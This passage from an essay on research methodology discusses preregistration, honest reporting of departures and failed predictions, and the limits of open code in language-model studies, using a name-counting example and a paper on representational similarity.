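Suppose she gets 84 under A and 66 under B, then rereads the stories and finds that some of the hits for Iris are flowers. One story under A and eight under B counted only because of a flower. Without them, the counts are 83 and 58, the interval runs from 0.9 to 11.0 points, and the result would be "supported" under her rule.

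The correction is right, because a flower isn't a character. But she looked for errors only after an inconclusive result, and might not have looked if the first count had supported her hypothesis. She should report the registered count and its verdict first, then give the corrected count and say when and why she corrected it. The verdict remains inconclusive. If she still thinks the gap is real, she can register a rule that excludes flowers and generate another batch.

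Some departures do less harm. If the provider's service had failed after 400 stories per prompt, before she had counted anything, the smaller sample would have made the interval slightly wider without favouring either answer. She would still report it, because readers need to know about every departure to judge which were harmless and which were convenient.

### A paper that lists its failed predictions

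*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) is an example of this kind of reporting in a large project on another subject. It studies how similar different AI models' internal representations are, meaning the lists of numbers that the models compute for an image or a piece of text. Some researchers think these representations become more alike as models improve, while others, who have measured the similarity differently, disagree. Shi and colleagues argue that the disagreement comes partly from the choice of measure.

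Besides "preregistered", they use three narrower labels:

- A prediction is **frozen** if they computed it from the properties of individual models before comparing any of the new models with others.
- An analysis is **exploratory** if it had no decision rule fixed in advance, or if the plan called it exploratory.
- An analysis is **post hoc** if they formulated the statement it tests after seeing the result.

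The paper presents exploratory and post hoc results as descriptions rather than tests. An appendix lists every registered prediction and its outcome, with failures in bold. Eleven of its 31 rows contain at least one failed prediction.

| What they studied | Rows | Rows with a failed prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Existing vision and language models | 12 | 2 |
| Two simple models that their theorems describe | 4 | 2 |
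| Image networks outside the theorems' assumptions | 15 | 7 |

Four other rows have neither a failed prediction nor a clean success. In one, Shi and colleagues cancelled the test because every method for making the prediction failed a preliminary check. Two were undecided. In the fourth, the decision rule returned the verdict "genuine global loss", which they say is false as worded. The row count is only a rough score, because one row can cover nine successful tests and another a single minor prediction. Still, the table shows that the theory has trouble mainly in the trained image networks.

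One failure began as a pattern in a single family of language models, BLOOMZ. Larger BLOOMZ models had representations more similar to those of image models, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between size and similarity. When the team corrected the scores for chance similarity, the correlation fell to −0.02. They worked out an explanation afterwards and predicted that the same correction would lower the correlation by at least 0.10 in a second family, LLaMA-1. The correlation there fell from 0.68 to −0.85. But they had only three sizes of LLaMA-1, so the p-value could not have been below 1/6, and they didn't treat this as a confirmatory test.

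They then registered a confirmatory test on seven models from a third family, Pythia. The correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.89, so they reported that the prediction was "not confirmed" and didn't run three further tests that depended on its success. Under their theory, the correction removes the trend only where chance similarity grows fast enough with size, which it didn't in Pythia. The result is therefore consistent with their theory but rules out the simpler claim that the correction always removes the trend.

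Another prediction failed because of a badly designed rule. The rule had two parts, and the more important one held in all 12 cases. The other required one average to fall inside a narrow interval. Shi and colleagues noted in the plan, before the runs, that this had only about a 46% chance of happening even if the true averages were equal. The average fell outside the interval for two of three measures, and they recorded the whole prediction as falsified. They were right to report it this way, but the plan shouldn't have included a rule that a true claim would fail more than half the time.

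They also list 12 departures from their plans and seven design errors. Many are tiny. For example, two versions of their software had to agree, but some values differed by less than one part in ten trillion, which was technically a failure. They accepted the difference and disclosed that they did so after seeing the result. For the Pythia test, they wrote the text for each possible outcome in advance. The name researcher can do the same with little effort by drafting her three possible verdicts before she generates any stories.

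The paper has weaknesses as an example to follow. The evidence for the order of events is the team's own log and file creation times, which is weaker than an outside registry's time stamp. Ten of the frozen files aren't public yet. The abstract cites supporting experiments on existing models and on the two simple ones but omits the image networks, where most of the failures occurred, though the introduction mentions them. Even so, readers can check the predictions against the results in one table, whereas the critics of Protzko and colleagues' retracted paper had to make that comparison themselves.

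### What open code leaves out

Many researchers feel that publishing their code makes registration unnecessary. Søgaard and colleagues nearly agree, concluding that registration is less urgent in fields that already share their materials and make replication easy.

Open code shows how a researcher got from her data to her result, but not what else she tried. The researcher studying names has a final script that uses the request "Write a short story" at temperature 1. Weeks ago, she deleted "Write a story" from it, along with the lower temperature and the code that counted mentions. If she releases that script with her 200 stories, anyone can reproduce 37 against 13, but nothing in the files will suggest that she made 34 other requests.

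Vaccaro gives more serious examples. A researcher might test GPT-4, Claude and Gemini but report results only from GPT-4, or try several rules for reading the answers and describe only the one she kept. The published code would run perfectly in both cases. A public history of changes to the code helps a little, but it includes only the versions someone chose to save and omits prompts the researcher tried in a chat window.

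An inexpensive rerun may still reveal that a result was due to luck, but readers can find the results of the other combinations only in the log or in a registration that describes the earlier attempts.

A registered plan can't reveal mistakes in the code that carries it out. For example, someone could have found the labelling bug in the LessWrong blogger's code by reading the code, but not by reading only the plan.

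### Does registration discourage discovery?

Critics of registration most often worry that it will make research less adventurous. Epidemiologists argued about this more than a decade ago, and Søgaard and colleagues quote two opponents who feared for "the quirky, brilliant work that is not enterprise-driven". The sceptic in their paper adds that if registration becomes prestigious, or makes a paper easier to publish, supervisors will steer students towards testing safe hypotheses. The paper's defender of registration replies that he would welcome such a bias.

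The sceptic also compares two researchers, Ann and Bob, who both expect a certain technique to beat its rivals. Ann finds that a different technique does better and publishes that result, pretending she had predicted it. Bob keeps looking for new datasets until his favourite wins. The sceptic thinks Ann has done less damage, and that someone who is free to change her hypothesis is less tempted to choose data that fit it. That seems right, but Ann could say the result surprised her instead of pretending she had predicted it, and the defender sees no reason why registration should forbid that.

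Søgaard and colleagues propose requiring registration only for confirmatory work where a false positive could do serious harm, as in medical or legal applications. A researcher whose registered study turns into something else could reclassify it, and journals would accept unregistered papers marked as exploratory by their authors. A surprising finding would remain publishable, and the label would serve only to help readers judge how much weight to give it.

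Whether labels would work depends on how reviewers treat them. Lange and colleagues surveyed 115 articles in biostatistics and concluded that most published studies of statistical methods are essentially exploratory, though researchers sometimes present them as confirmatory. Researchers may do this because they expect the exploratory label to count against them. Lange and colleagues want both kinds of work to have equal standing and to be equally transparent and reproducible. They consider exploration better for finding what might work and confirmation better for weeding out false positives.

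The worry seems exaggerated for small studies of language models. The name researcher registered nothing while she was exploring. She had to fill in the form, which took an afternoon, only when she wanted other people to believe the result.

The sceptic's point about commitment is harder to dismiss, because people who have publicly predicted a result have a reputation to defend and may interpret the data more generously. A clear decision rule limits this, since 68 against 64 counts against the researcher's prediction however she feels about it. But the rule can't stop her from looking harder for errors after a disappointing result than after a pleasing one, as she did with the flowers.

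### Registration and weak theory

Szollosi and colleagues (2020) object in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* that registration doesn't repair a weak theory. The name researcher's theory is that a prompt asking for a novelist makes the model choose literary names. It doesn't specify which names are literary, so if her five names aren't more common under prompt A, she can say that the model uses other literary names. If they are more common, a registered test can establish that difference but not its cause, which might be the word "distinctive" in prompt A rather than the request for a novelist.

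Shi and colleagues made a more precise prediction. Their theory implied that, for a simple mathematical model, two differently trained learners would order a set of distances identically in 90% of cases once each had about 14 billion examples. At 2 billion examples, 7 of 96 pairs agreed, and at 17 billion, 94 did. A wrong theory would have been unlikely to predict this, so the result is much stronger evidence than a correct guess about which of two prompts scores higher.

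The same paper also provides evidence for the objection. One registered prediction about the image networks failed, and Shi and colleagues list it among their design errors because it went beyond what the theorem covered. Registering the prediction didn't make them notice the gap between the theorem and the test, but it did mean they had to explain the failure afterwards.

The objection has less force against a purely descriptive claim. If the researcher claims only that this checkpoint uses these five names more often under prompt A, she can test that on 840 new stories without a theory of literary names. She would need a theory to explain the difference or predict the effect of another prompt.
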